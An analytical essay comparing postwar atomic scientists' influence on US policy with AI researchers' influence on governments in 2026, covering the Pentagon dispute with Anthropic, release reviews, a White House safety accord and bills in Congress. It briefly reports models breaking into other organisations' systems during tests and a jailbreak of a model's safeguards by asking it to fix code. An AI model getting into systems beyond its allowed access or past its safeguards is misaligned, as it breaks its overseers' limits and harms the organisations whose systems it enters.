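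The scientists did not get the open science they had campaigned for. The Act classed all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for power as "restricted data". This information was secret from the start unless the AEC released it, whereas ordinary classification requires an official to decide that a document is secret. The maximum penalty for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States was death, harsher than anything in the May-Johnson bill. According to *Scientists and Politicians* (Lanouette 2009), a Military Liaison Committee, also required by the Act, came to dominate weapons policy.

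### The failure of international control

The scientists wanted international control even more than civilian control, but understood less about how to get it. In March 1946 a State Department panel with Oppenheimer as its leading physicist produced *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The panel argued that inspection alone would fail, because the same mines and plants could supply either power stations or bombs, and a national government would always be tempted to cheat. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run the dangerous plants. If a country then seized a plant, everyone would see it and have time to react. The panel acknowledged that adopting the plan and putting it into operation would both take considerable time, during which the United States would still have its bombs.

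Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations (UN) in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the steps, so that countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons before working out the controls. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory when only the Americans had bombs, while Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. The talks were deadlocked by 1948.

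American scientists could do little to change Soviet policy by persuading Americans. Inkstick describes how four of them at Oak Ridge wrote to 154 mostly American and British leaders about creating a world government. They received more than 100 replies, but none of the people who replied could change Soviet policy. The scientists still had influence in Washington, where officials had adopted a plan that Oppenheimer helped to write. But the plan's failure left the scientists without a workable proposal just as relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse.

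### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing light nuclei, such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A fission bomb supplies the heat and pressure to start the reaction. Physicists had discussed the idea, which they called the Super, since 1942. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that most of the participants in the debate over the Super changed sides, and that Teller was the most consistent. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on it during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported it again from 1947. Lawrence joined them in opposition in 1945 but campaigned for the bomb in 1949.

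After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the AEC asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash programme to build the Super, or hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. Eight of its nine members attended, and none would endorse giving the Super high priority. They thought that an imaginative, concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years, but that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it. They still supported work on other nuclear weapons, and their report recommends studying how to produce more fission material and putting more effort into atomic weapons for the battlefield.

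The majority's statement describes a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs but only 20 to 100 times the area of damage. A blast spreads through a volume, so the radius of destruction grows roughly as the cube root of the energy E, and the area as E^(2/3). Raising the energy 1,000 times therefore raises the area only 100 times. About 100 ordinary bombs could devastate as much land as the largest Super the committee considered, and the United States was already building a large stock of them. The members concluded that the country could retaliate for a Soviet Super without having one of its own.

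Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build one, as an example to other countries. Fermi and Rabi also called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge against it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

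The AEC's commissioners split three to two against developing the Super at that time. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, their chairman, Lilienthal (1949), told Truman that the extra damage it could do to the Soviet Union was not significant enough to justify the harm to American policy. Gordon Dean, one of the two dissenters, replied that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and have no good effect on the Kremlin. He wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and build the bomb if that failed.

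The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, also told the Secretary of Defense that the scientists were outside their jurisdiction in suggesting strategic policy, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. McMahon, the scientists' ally in 1946, argued for a crash effort in the longest letter he had ever sent Truman. The Secretary of Defense, one of three members of a committee advising Truman, sent him the Joint Chiefs' view without going through the other two. When the committee met Truman on 31 January 1950, he asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes, according to Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb*.

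That day's announcement was deliberately mild. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said only that the AEC would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

On its own, this was one lost argument, and officials kept consulting the people who had lost it. That spring Pike, the AEC's acting chairman, told the Secretary of State that the General Advisory Committee had been examining the UN plan for international control. The government also expanded fission production, built battlefield weapons and constructed new reactors, all of which the committee had favoured in some form. But the armed forces wanted those things anyway, so a better test of the committee's influence is its one request to give up a weapon, which failed.

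The physicist Herbert York, first director of the weapons laboratory that Teller had lobbied for, later judged the committee's advice basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Coffey thinks the advice could not have made any real difference, because the Soviet Union was already working on its own hydrogen bomb and would have succeeded eventually. Both may be correct, since a delay could have been safe without preventing the weapon. The committee got one forecast wrong. It thought the Soviet Union was by no means certain to have a Super within ten years, but the Soviets built one in six.

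### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer remained an adviser after 1950, though with less and less influence. In November 1953 William Borden, who had directed the staff of McMahon's committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut Oppenheimer off from secret information while the AEC investigated. Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 and now managed the AEC, signed the letter of charges. It cited Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, his false statements to wartime security officers, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

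At the hearing in April 1954, the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned Oppenheimer about the committee's 1949 advice. Oppenheimer said its opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. Robb then read him the sentence about never producing the bomb, and Oppenheimer conceded that the committee had opposed the programme and not just a crash effort, as Time's *National Affairs* reported.

Rabi told the board that the proceeding was unnecessary. Oppenheimer was a consultant, he said, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (edited transcript in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance on 29 June, by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. It could have ended his advisory role by letting the contract lapse, but the hearing also punished him publicly, where other advisers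 could see it.

The written decision cited Oppenheimer's character and associations. Lewis Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, deliberately left the hydrogen bomb out of it to avoid alienating other scientists, according to *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*, the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Strauss evidently expected scientists to see the case as a penalty for unwelcome advice, and he still needed them. The case had some factual basis, because Oppenheimer had lied to security officers during the war and admitted it. But in December 2022, 55 years after his death, the government vacated the decision. Granholm (2022) said in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* that the process had been flawed and had broken the AEC's own regulations.

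### Why governments could disregard the scientists

The movement won in 1945 by arguing in public, and secrecy made that much harder in 1949. The General Advisory Committee wanted the government to declassify enough about the Super for an open statement of policy. The commissioners agreed that public discussion would give nothing away, since the principles were already well known. But in a letter to Lilienthal on the day of his decision, Truman asked for no further official statements without his approval. In March the AEC made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue containing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Scientists with clearances could not discuss what they knew, and officials could always dismiss those without clearances as uninformed. After Groves classified his petition, Szilard decided that the "SECRET"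 stamp was the most powerful weapon to come out of the Manhattan Project.

Groves also looked for wrongdoing he could punish Szilard for. He wrote to Frederick Lindemann, now Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, to whom Szilard had first proposed secrecy in 1935. Groves asked whether Szilard had told the British anything classified, which might have exposed him to prosecution under the Espionage Act, but found nothing he could use. Less famous scientists had less protection, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few of the petition's signers continued to work on weapons. Many could not get a clearance, but others had moral objections, so it is unclear how many the government shut out.

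The pressure grew after 1946. The physicist Edward Condon, head of the National Bureau of Standards and a prominent member of the movement, spent years under suspicion of associating with spies, although no investigation found him guilty. After Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950, the FBI kept a close watch on scientists who favoured arms control. The movement also damaged itself. In 1946 one of its committees dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied any political motive, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that it was trying to purge possible Communist influence. Members also began to label their political opinions carefully as separate from scientific fact. This was reasonable, but in doing so they gave up their earlier claim that expertise entitled them to speak on policy. By 1950 the movement had more or less collapsed for lack of money and political support.

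Dependence on government money probably mattered too, though the evidence is thinner. In June 1945 the Scientific Panel told the Secretary of War that a billion dollars a year seemed appropriate for atomic research, half the cost of the whole Manhattan Project. Only a government could pay that much, and its support was not guaranteed. Hewlett and Duncan record in *Atomic Shield* that in 1947 the AEC's director of research advised it to support basic research only with great caution. Oppenheimer urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly, partly so that physicists could get back to work. But dependence on government money did not always prevent dissent, since he and his colleagues opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

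Politicians who disliked the advice could also find other experts. The commissioners warned Truman in 1949 that several scientists had become "missionaries" for the Super. Their case had some merit. Teller had written to Fermi in 1945 that if such a bomb was possible, scientists could only delay it by some years, and that knowing the full danger would give international control a sounder basis. A politician looking for support needs only a small minority of experts to agree. If one prominent physicist in ten favours a weapon, a senator who consults ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one supporter.

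Teller and Lawrence used the same access in 1957. On 24 June, while American diplomats in London were proposing a temporary halt to tests, they visited Eisenhower with a colleague, Mark Mills. They told him the United States could now make a hydrogen bomb with 95% less fallout, the Federation of American Scientists reported that October. Two days later, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, Eisenhower predicted an "absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, but no such bomb ever appeared. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, remained sceptical and urged him not to reverse his position on a test ban.

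Once the government had the knowledge and the laboratories, it could also manage without any particular scientist. The commissioners had been wrong to tell Truman that an all-out hydrogen bomb programme needed the scientific community's support and probably wouldn't get it unless leading scientists agreed with the policy. Some physicists refused to take part, but Teller had estimated in 1944 that about 100 scientists and technicians would be enough. The work stalled in 1950 for technical reasons, until Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way to use the radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fuel. The first full test came on 1 November 1952, almost exactly three years after the advice against the programme. The commissioners had thought it would probably take at least three years, so the refusals caused no obvious delay.

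Soviet conduct also damaged the scientists' programme. Their proposals depended on an agreement with Stalin, who in 1948 backed a Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 confirmed the scientists' forecast that secrecy would fail, but it made their policy less popular. Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the Smyth Report and one of the three commissioners who opposed the Super, thought the test had made the Baruch Plan obsolete and wanted new negotiations. Most politicians wanted bigger weapons instead. Truman learned of Fuchs's confession only days before he decided to develop the Super.

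I would weigh these causes differently from year to year. Investigations and lost clearances cannot explain much about the scientists' defeat in January 1950, when Oppenheimer still had his clearance and chaired the main advisory committee. Soviet actions and rival experts explain it better, and secrecy kept the scientists from appealing to the public as they had in 1945. Retaliation mattered more afterwards, because it made similar opposition risky for the next adviser.

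### Later successes in arms control

Several later episodes suggest that scientists kept some influence. How strong that evidence is depends on whether, in each case, they changed a decision or supplied a reason for something politicians already wanted.

Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee in late 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Until then he had heard about nuclear testing mostly from Strauss, Teller and Lawrence. Time's *The Atom* describes scientists "at one another's throats" over a test ban, with Teller arguing that nobody could reliably detect Soviet cheating. Bethe headed a presidential study of that question. Technical talks with the Soviet Union followed in the summer of 1958, and both countries suspended testing that autumn. Eisenhower had already been considering a halt, but he no longer heard mainly from advisers who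 said it was impossible, which probably affected what he felt able to do. The new advisers' access still depended on the president. Lyndon Johnson overrode his science advisers on missile defence in 1967, and Richard Nixon abolished the committee in 1973 after some members had publicly opposed his projects.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, owed more to public pressure. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated an inhabited atoll and a Japanese fishing boat. Joseph Rotblat calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity (Gronlund 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*). Volunteers in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth, in which researchers found radioactive strontium from the tests. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered 11,000 scientists' signatures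 against testing in 1957, and a Senate subcommittee later asked him whether Communists had helped.

Scientists turned fallout, which ordinary people could not measure themselves, into a political problem, but they did not determine when leaders acted. In 1961 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov told Nikita Khrushchev that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev answered that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. Two years later, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev and John F. Kennedy agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty also suited both governments because it let them keep testing weapons underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The scientists helped to end most of the fallout but not the arms race, which many of them had cared about more.

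The Pugwash conferences, which Rotblat helped to found in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War as individuals, not as government representatives. Niels Bohr had suggested something similar in 1944, and Churchill had wanted to confine him for it. Pugwash could not set policy, but some participants advised their governments, so an argument made there could reach officials who would have dismissed it coming from a foreign diplomat. Because Pugwash worked through these advisers, its effects are hard to measure, and most of the evidence is testimony from participants and sympathisers.

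The best-documented case is missile defence. In 1967 Johnson decided to deploy interceptors carrying nuclear warheads, and the Army planned to put 13 of the 17 sites near major cities. Residents objected to having hydrogen bombs in their suburbs. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, gave them talks and fact sheets, and Pentagon officials who came to brief the public faced people who knew enough to challenge them. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could fool the system with decoys and other tricks. Members of Congress read the article, which gave the two men a new way to oppose the system after they had failed to stop it as government advisers.

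Gronlund credits this opposition with the cancellation of the system in March 1969. That is true of the original plan, but von Hippel notes that Nixon moved the interceptors away from the cities and renamed the system. The Senate approved money for the first two sites only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Nixon then used the system as a bargaining chip, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and its 1974 protocol limited each country to one site with 100 interceptors. The scientists do seem to have changed the outcome in this case, since without them a system that two presidents supported would probably have grown much larger. But they needed the residents' anger, which had nothing to do with strategic theory.

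They also had to persuade Soviet officials, who at first saw nothing wrong with defending their own cities. American scientists argued at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that defences would lead an opponent to build more missiles. Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, credited these discussions with helping to produce the treaty. He was not a neutral judge, since he had helped to run the study group, but he knew how Soviet officials thought.

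In the 1980s scientists solved a narrower problem. The two governments had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but had not ratified the treaty because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Soviet Union wanted to use distant earthquake detectors, and the United States wanted to use a cable in a shaft beside the bomb. A small group that included von Hippel and the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov proposed that each country explode a device while teams from both measured it by both methods. The countries did this in 1988, the earthquake detectors proved accurate enough, and both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. Gronlund thinks a few scientists were responsible for the ratification. They clearly resolved the disagreement over measurement, but Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted to limit testing, and the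 same proposal would probably have failed under Stalin.

### What they lost, and when

In 1942 and 1943, when the Army took over the bomb project, physicists lost control over whether the work went ahead. They never regained it, and the refusals of 1950 made little difference. They had power as a mass lobby from October 1945 until the Atomic Energy Act passed the following summer, but had lost almost all of it by 1950. That power returned in the late 1950s over fallout and again in 1968 over missile defence, each time because the public felt personally threatened.

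In January 1950, official advisers failed to stop a major new weapon, but they had never tried to stop one before, so they may not have lost a power they once had. In 1954 they lost the assurance that honest advice given in secret would not later be used against them. Science advisers regained access to the president in 1957, but Oppenheimer was not among them.

Scientists kept their influence over technical questions that political choices depended on, such as whether a nuclear test could be detected or a missile interceptor fooled. They were most effective when some people with power already wanted restraint and needed evidence that it would work. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* suggests that the system they helped to create is part of the reason nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation and luck are at least as plausible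 as explanations. Arms control agreements also needed continued political support. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty about 30 years after signing it, and Mian (2019) points out that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted about as long.

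## How governments have responded to AI researchers

A group has influence when it leads officials to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Access to officials and attention from the public are not enough to show influence. Sam Altman has access, since he said in the summer of 2026 that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development, according to Axios. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts won enormous attention, but neither fact shows that a government did anything differently.

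Researchers' influence is hard to detect because officials often have several reasons to make the same decision. Suppose a government would adopt a safety rule 60% of the time after a serious security incident alone, and 75% of the time if researchers had also warned it. If it adopts the rule, the chance that it would not have done so without the warning is 15/75, or 20%, assuming that warnings never discourage officials from adopting a rule. If the two rates were 90% and 95%, the chance would be only about 5%. These invented figures show why a warning that coincides with an incident deserves less credit than its timing suggests. The details of a decision are better evidence of influence if researchers had asked for them and nothing else would have suggested them.

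Most of the letters were addressed to the US government, so most of the evidence comes from the United States. Since June 2026, governments have taken five actions that resemble what researchers wanted.

| Action | Nearest request from researchers | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| June: US order on voluntary review before release | Outside testing of new models | Models' hacking ability |
| June: withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then limits on GPT-5.6 | A legal power to block unsafe releases | A reported way around Fable's safeguards, perhaps hostility to Anthropic |
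| September: White House accord | Outside audits and better containment | Break-ins by models during tests |
| By December: bills in Congress | A regulator, liability and a way to slow down | Incidents, elections, the President's use of his powers |
| September and November: calls by the UN Secretary-General | International coordination | Incidents, pressure from member states |

In the Pentagon dispute, the government did the opposite of what many researchers asked.

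### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept that wording. The company refused on 26 February.

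On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, though he could have simply bought from another supplier. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also cover defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. Congress passed the law behind this order in 2018, when it was worried about foreign suppliers such as Huawei and Kaspersky.

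The department relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had ample support for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for President Trump. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

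The department had a reasonable argument for wanting different terms. Elected governments, rather than software companies, normally decide which lawful operations an army carries out, and a commander may not want to depend on a supplier that objects to some of them. But that is a reason to change suppliers, not a reason for contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had asked their companies to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic, and OpenAI eventually signed a contract that left out one of those limits. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its own models out of autonomous weapons but did not change the government's policy. Other companies also learned that they could lose much more than one contract by refusing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues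 that OpenAI took note of this before signing. That is plausible, but it is a guess about OpenAI's motives.

### The order on voluntary review

The US government responded fairly quickly to AI researchers' warnings in 2023. That October, President Biden ordered the developers of the largest new models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so any influence researchers had through it lasted about 15 months.

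The Trump administration changed its approach to AI after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman attributes the change to Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a similar system from OpenAI. By May, officials had drafted an executive order under which a developer could voluntarily let the government and "trusted partners" examine a powerful model up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. The draft stated that it created no licensing requirement.

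According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the heads of the leading labs to a signing ceremony for an order, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had telephoned the President that morning and reportedly passed on fears in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. One source said that Trump disliked regulation and saw the order as "just something doomers wanted".

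If that source was right, the researchers' warnings may have hurt the order's chances by making it look like their project. But the order had other supporters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted it signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had asked for mandatory testing. On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical text, with the review period cut to 30 days. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, did too, but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

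The hacking ability of the new models explains this order much better than *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees did not publish until eight weeks after the order. Officials knew about that ability largely because Anthropic's researchers had tested Mythos, published what they found and held the model back. This warning was backed by evidence and probably had influence. It mainly affected when the government acted, since OpenAI soon had a comparable system and officials would have learned of the danger before long anyway.

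### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using them. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that evening to be sure of complying.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on its model Fable, which involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued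 that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier lab could release a new one. The government has not published the order or its reasons, so most of what is known comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the directive's most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product that had not previously needed a licence.

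The Commerce Department let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and deal with them. Customers began regaining access on 1 July, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

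Anthropic had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legally defined process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The government blocked a release without any such process, so it is very unlikely to have been granting Anthropic's request. The reported jailbreak is the simplest explanation. Some observers suspected that officials were singling Anthropic out because of the Pentagon dispute, and the government's silence makes that hard to rule out. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats and very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

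### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". According to Stratfor, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best route to a wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

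No published rule required OpenAI to wait for approval, but the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier, so a request was probably enough. This is why Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls the arrangement licensing in practice, despite the disclaimer in the June order. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. PYMNTS reported him as saying that officials had dismissed the risks, hired no experts and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system".

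The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In September a coalition asked for its release, arguing that Congress needed to see it before writing a law (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the public does not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Outside researchers therefore cannot judge whether the government's tests would catch the dangers they have warned about.

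The government now has considerable power over when companies release models, but that does little to slow AI research. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* worried about labs automating their research, which a lab can do with a model it has never released. Delaying a release could even widen the gap between the models a lab can use and those outsiders can study.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised four layers of protection for their most advanced models: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and only "morally binding", though federal legislation may follow, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Trump also backed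 the rapid building of data centres and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The first deadlines came from a meeting on 3 December. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Each is also to announce by then how it will keep its models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

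Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Much depends on details the White House has not announced, such as whether auditors may publish what they find and what happens to a company that ignores them. Audits would add little if a company could choose, pay and silence its own auditor.

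The promise about unexpected access closely matches the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests. Those break-ins are probably the main reason for the accord. The idea of outside audits is more likely to have come from researchers. The pause letter of March 2023 called for a strong system of auditing and certification, and many researchers had since worked on the details, so a proposal was ready when the incidents made officials want to act. But officials could easily have thought of the same remedy themselves, since listed companies already have internal controls, outside auditors and board committees for their finances.

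The scientists' letter of 13 October came two weeks after the accord, so it cannot have caused it. Its roughly 400 signers said voluntary commitments were not enough, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. They wanted shared containment standards, but under the December deadlines each company still sets its own.

### Bills in Congress

By early December members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None of them is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

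- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms their models cause. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

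The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted, because it covers development as well as release. The 2023 pause letter had also called for a dedicated regulator and for liability. This overlap is some of the best evidence that researchers have shaped what legislators consider, although a bill under consideration can still be far from passing.

Other causes could have produced much of the same legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November after a campaign in which candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters who care about these issues may support regulating AI companies without having thought about extinction. Trump's handling of Anthropic and OpenAI also gave his opponents a reason to legislate. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict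 a dangerous model temporarily, but with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law would limit the President's power as well as the labs'.

Any bill that passes would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. If Congress passes a strong law in 2027, the requirements that only researchers had asked for, such as limits on automated AI research, will be better evidence of their influence than the rules on chatbots for children.

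### An international way to slow down

Researchers have had high-level access at the United Nations. In September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that Secretary-General António Guterres had called the day before for "responsible pacing" of AI. Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same day. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments that week in declaring that people must keep control of AI.

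On 23 November Guterres went further and called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The break-in at Hugging Face helped to prompt the September debate, and a UN scientific panel had just cited it when warning that existing safeguards were "unravelling". But researchers had probably influenced Guterres much earlier. In June 2023, two weeks after the statement on extinction risk, he said that the technology's own developers were sounding the loudest alarm and that the world should take them seriously. Officials rarely name their reasons so plainly. Researchers now have his support, but he cannot bind any country, his term ends this month, and governments have not yet made a decision.

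The researchers' main unmet request is for a means of slowing frontier development internationally. That would require at least an agreement between the United States and China, a definition of the work to be slowed, and a way for each side to check that the other was complying. The accord's reported terms cover none of these. The US government could begin without committing to a slowdown, for example by funding research on verification, which is close to what *Pacing the Frontier* asked for.

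Officials cite rivalry with China more than any other obstacle, and Trump temporarily cancelled even a voluntary order because of it. Another obstacle is that slowing the industry could cause a fall in share prices that voters would notice. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Sympathetic governments also disagree about what more is needed. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said in October that the EU's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, while the scientists called for a new international body in a letter published days later.

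A more modest recent change came on 11 October, when the Trump administration lifted its block on American labs giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. This restored testing cooperation between two allies, which is much easier than getting two rivals to limit what they build.

### Could the US government classify AI research?

A government that became seriously worried about AI might try to make the research secret instead of slowing it. American officials already have several powers to keep technical information secret, but none of them covers private AI research in general.

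Ordinary classification applies to information the government owns, produces or controls. President Obama's 2009 executive order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research unless it is clearly related to national security. Officials can therefore classify their own tests of a model, or work a lab does for them under a secret contract, but not a discovery the lab makes for itself. The 1946 atomic energy law and its 1954 successor go much further, making information about nuclear weapons secret no matter who produces it. They might apply to a bomb design generated by a model, but not to a better way of training models.

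Two other powers let the US government restrict private research in some circumstances. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, but a lab can avoid this by not applying for a patent. Export controls can stop a company from sharing unpublished technology with foreigners, including its own employees, which is a serious restriction in a field that employs so many foreigners. But these controls generally do not apply to published research.

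The US government would need a new law to classify AI research in general. Under the major questions doctrine, courts now expect Congress to clearly authorise any policy of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest modelling such a law on the Atomic Energy Act. Agencies would decide which kinds of AI research were secret, and anyone who published that research would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information.

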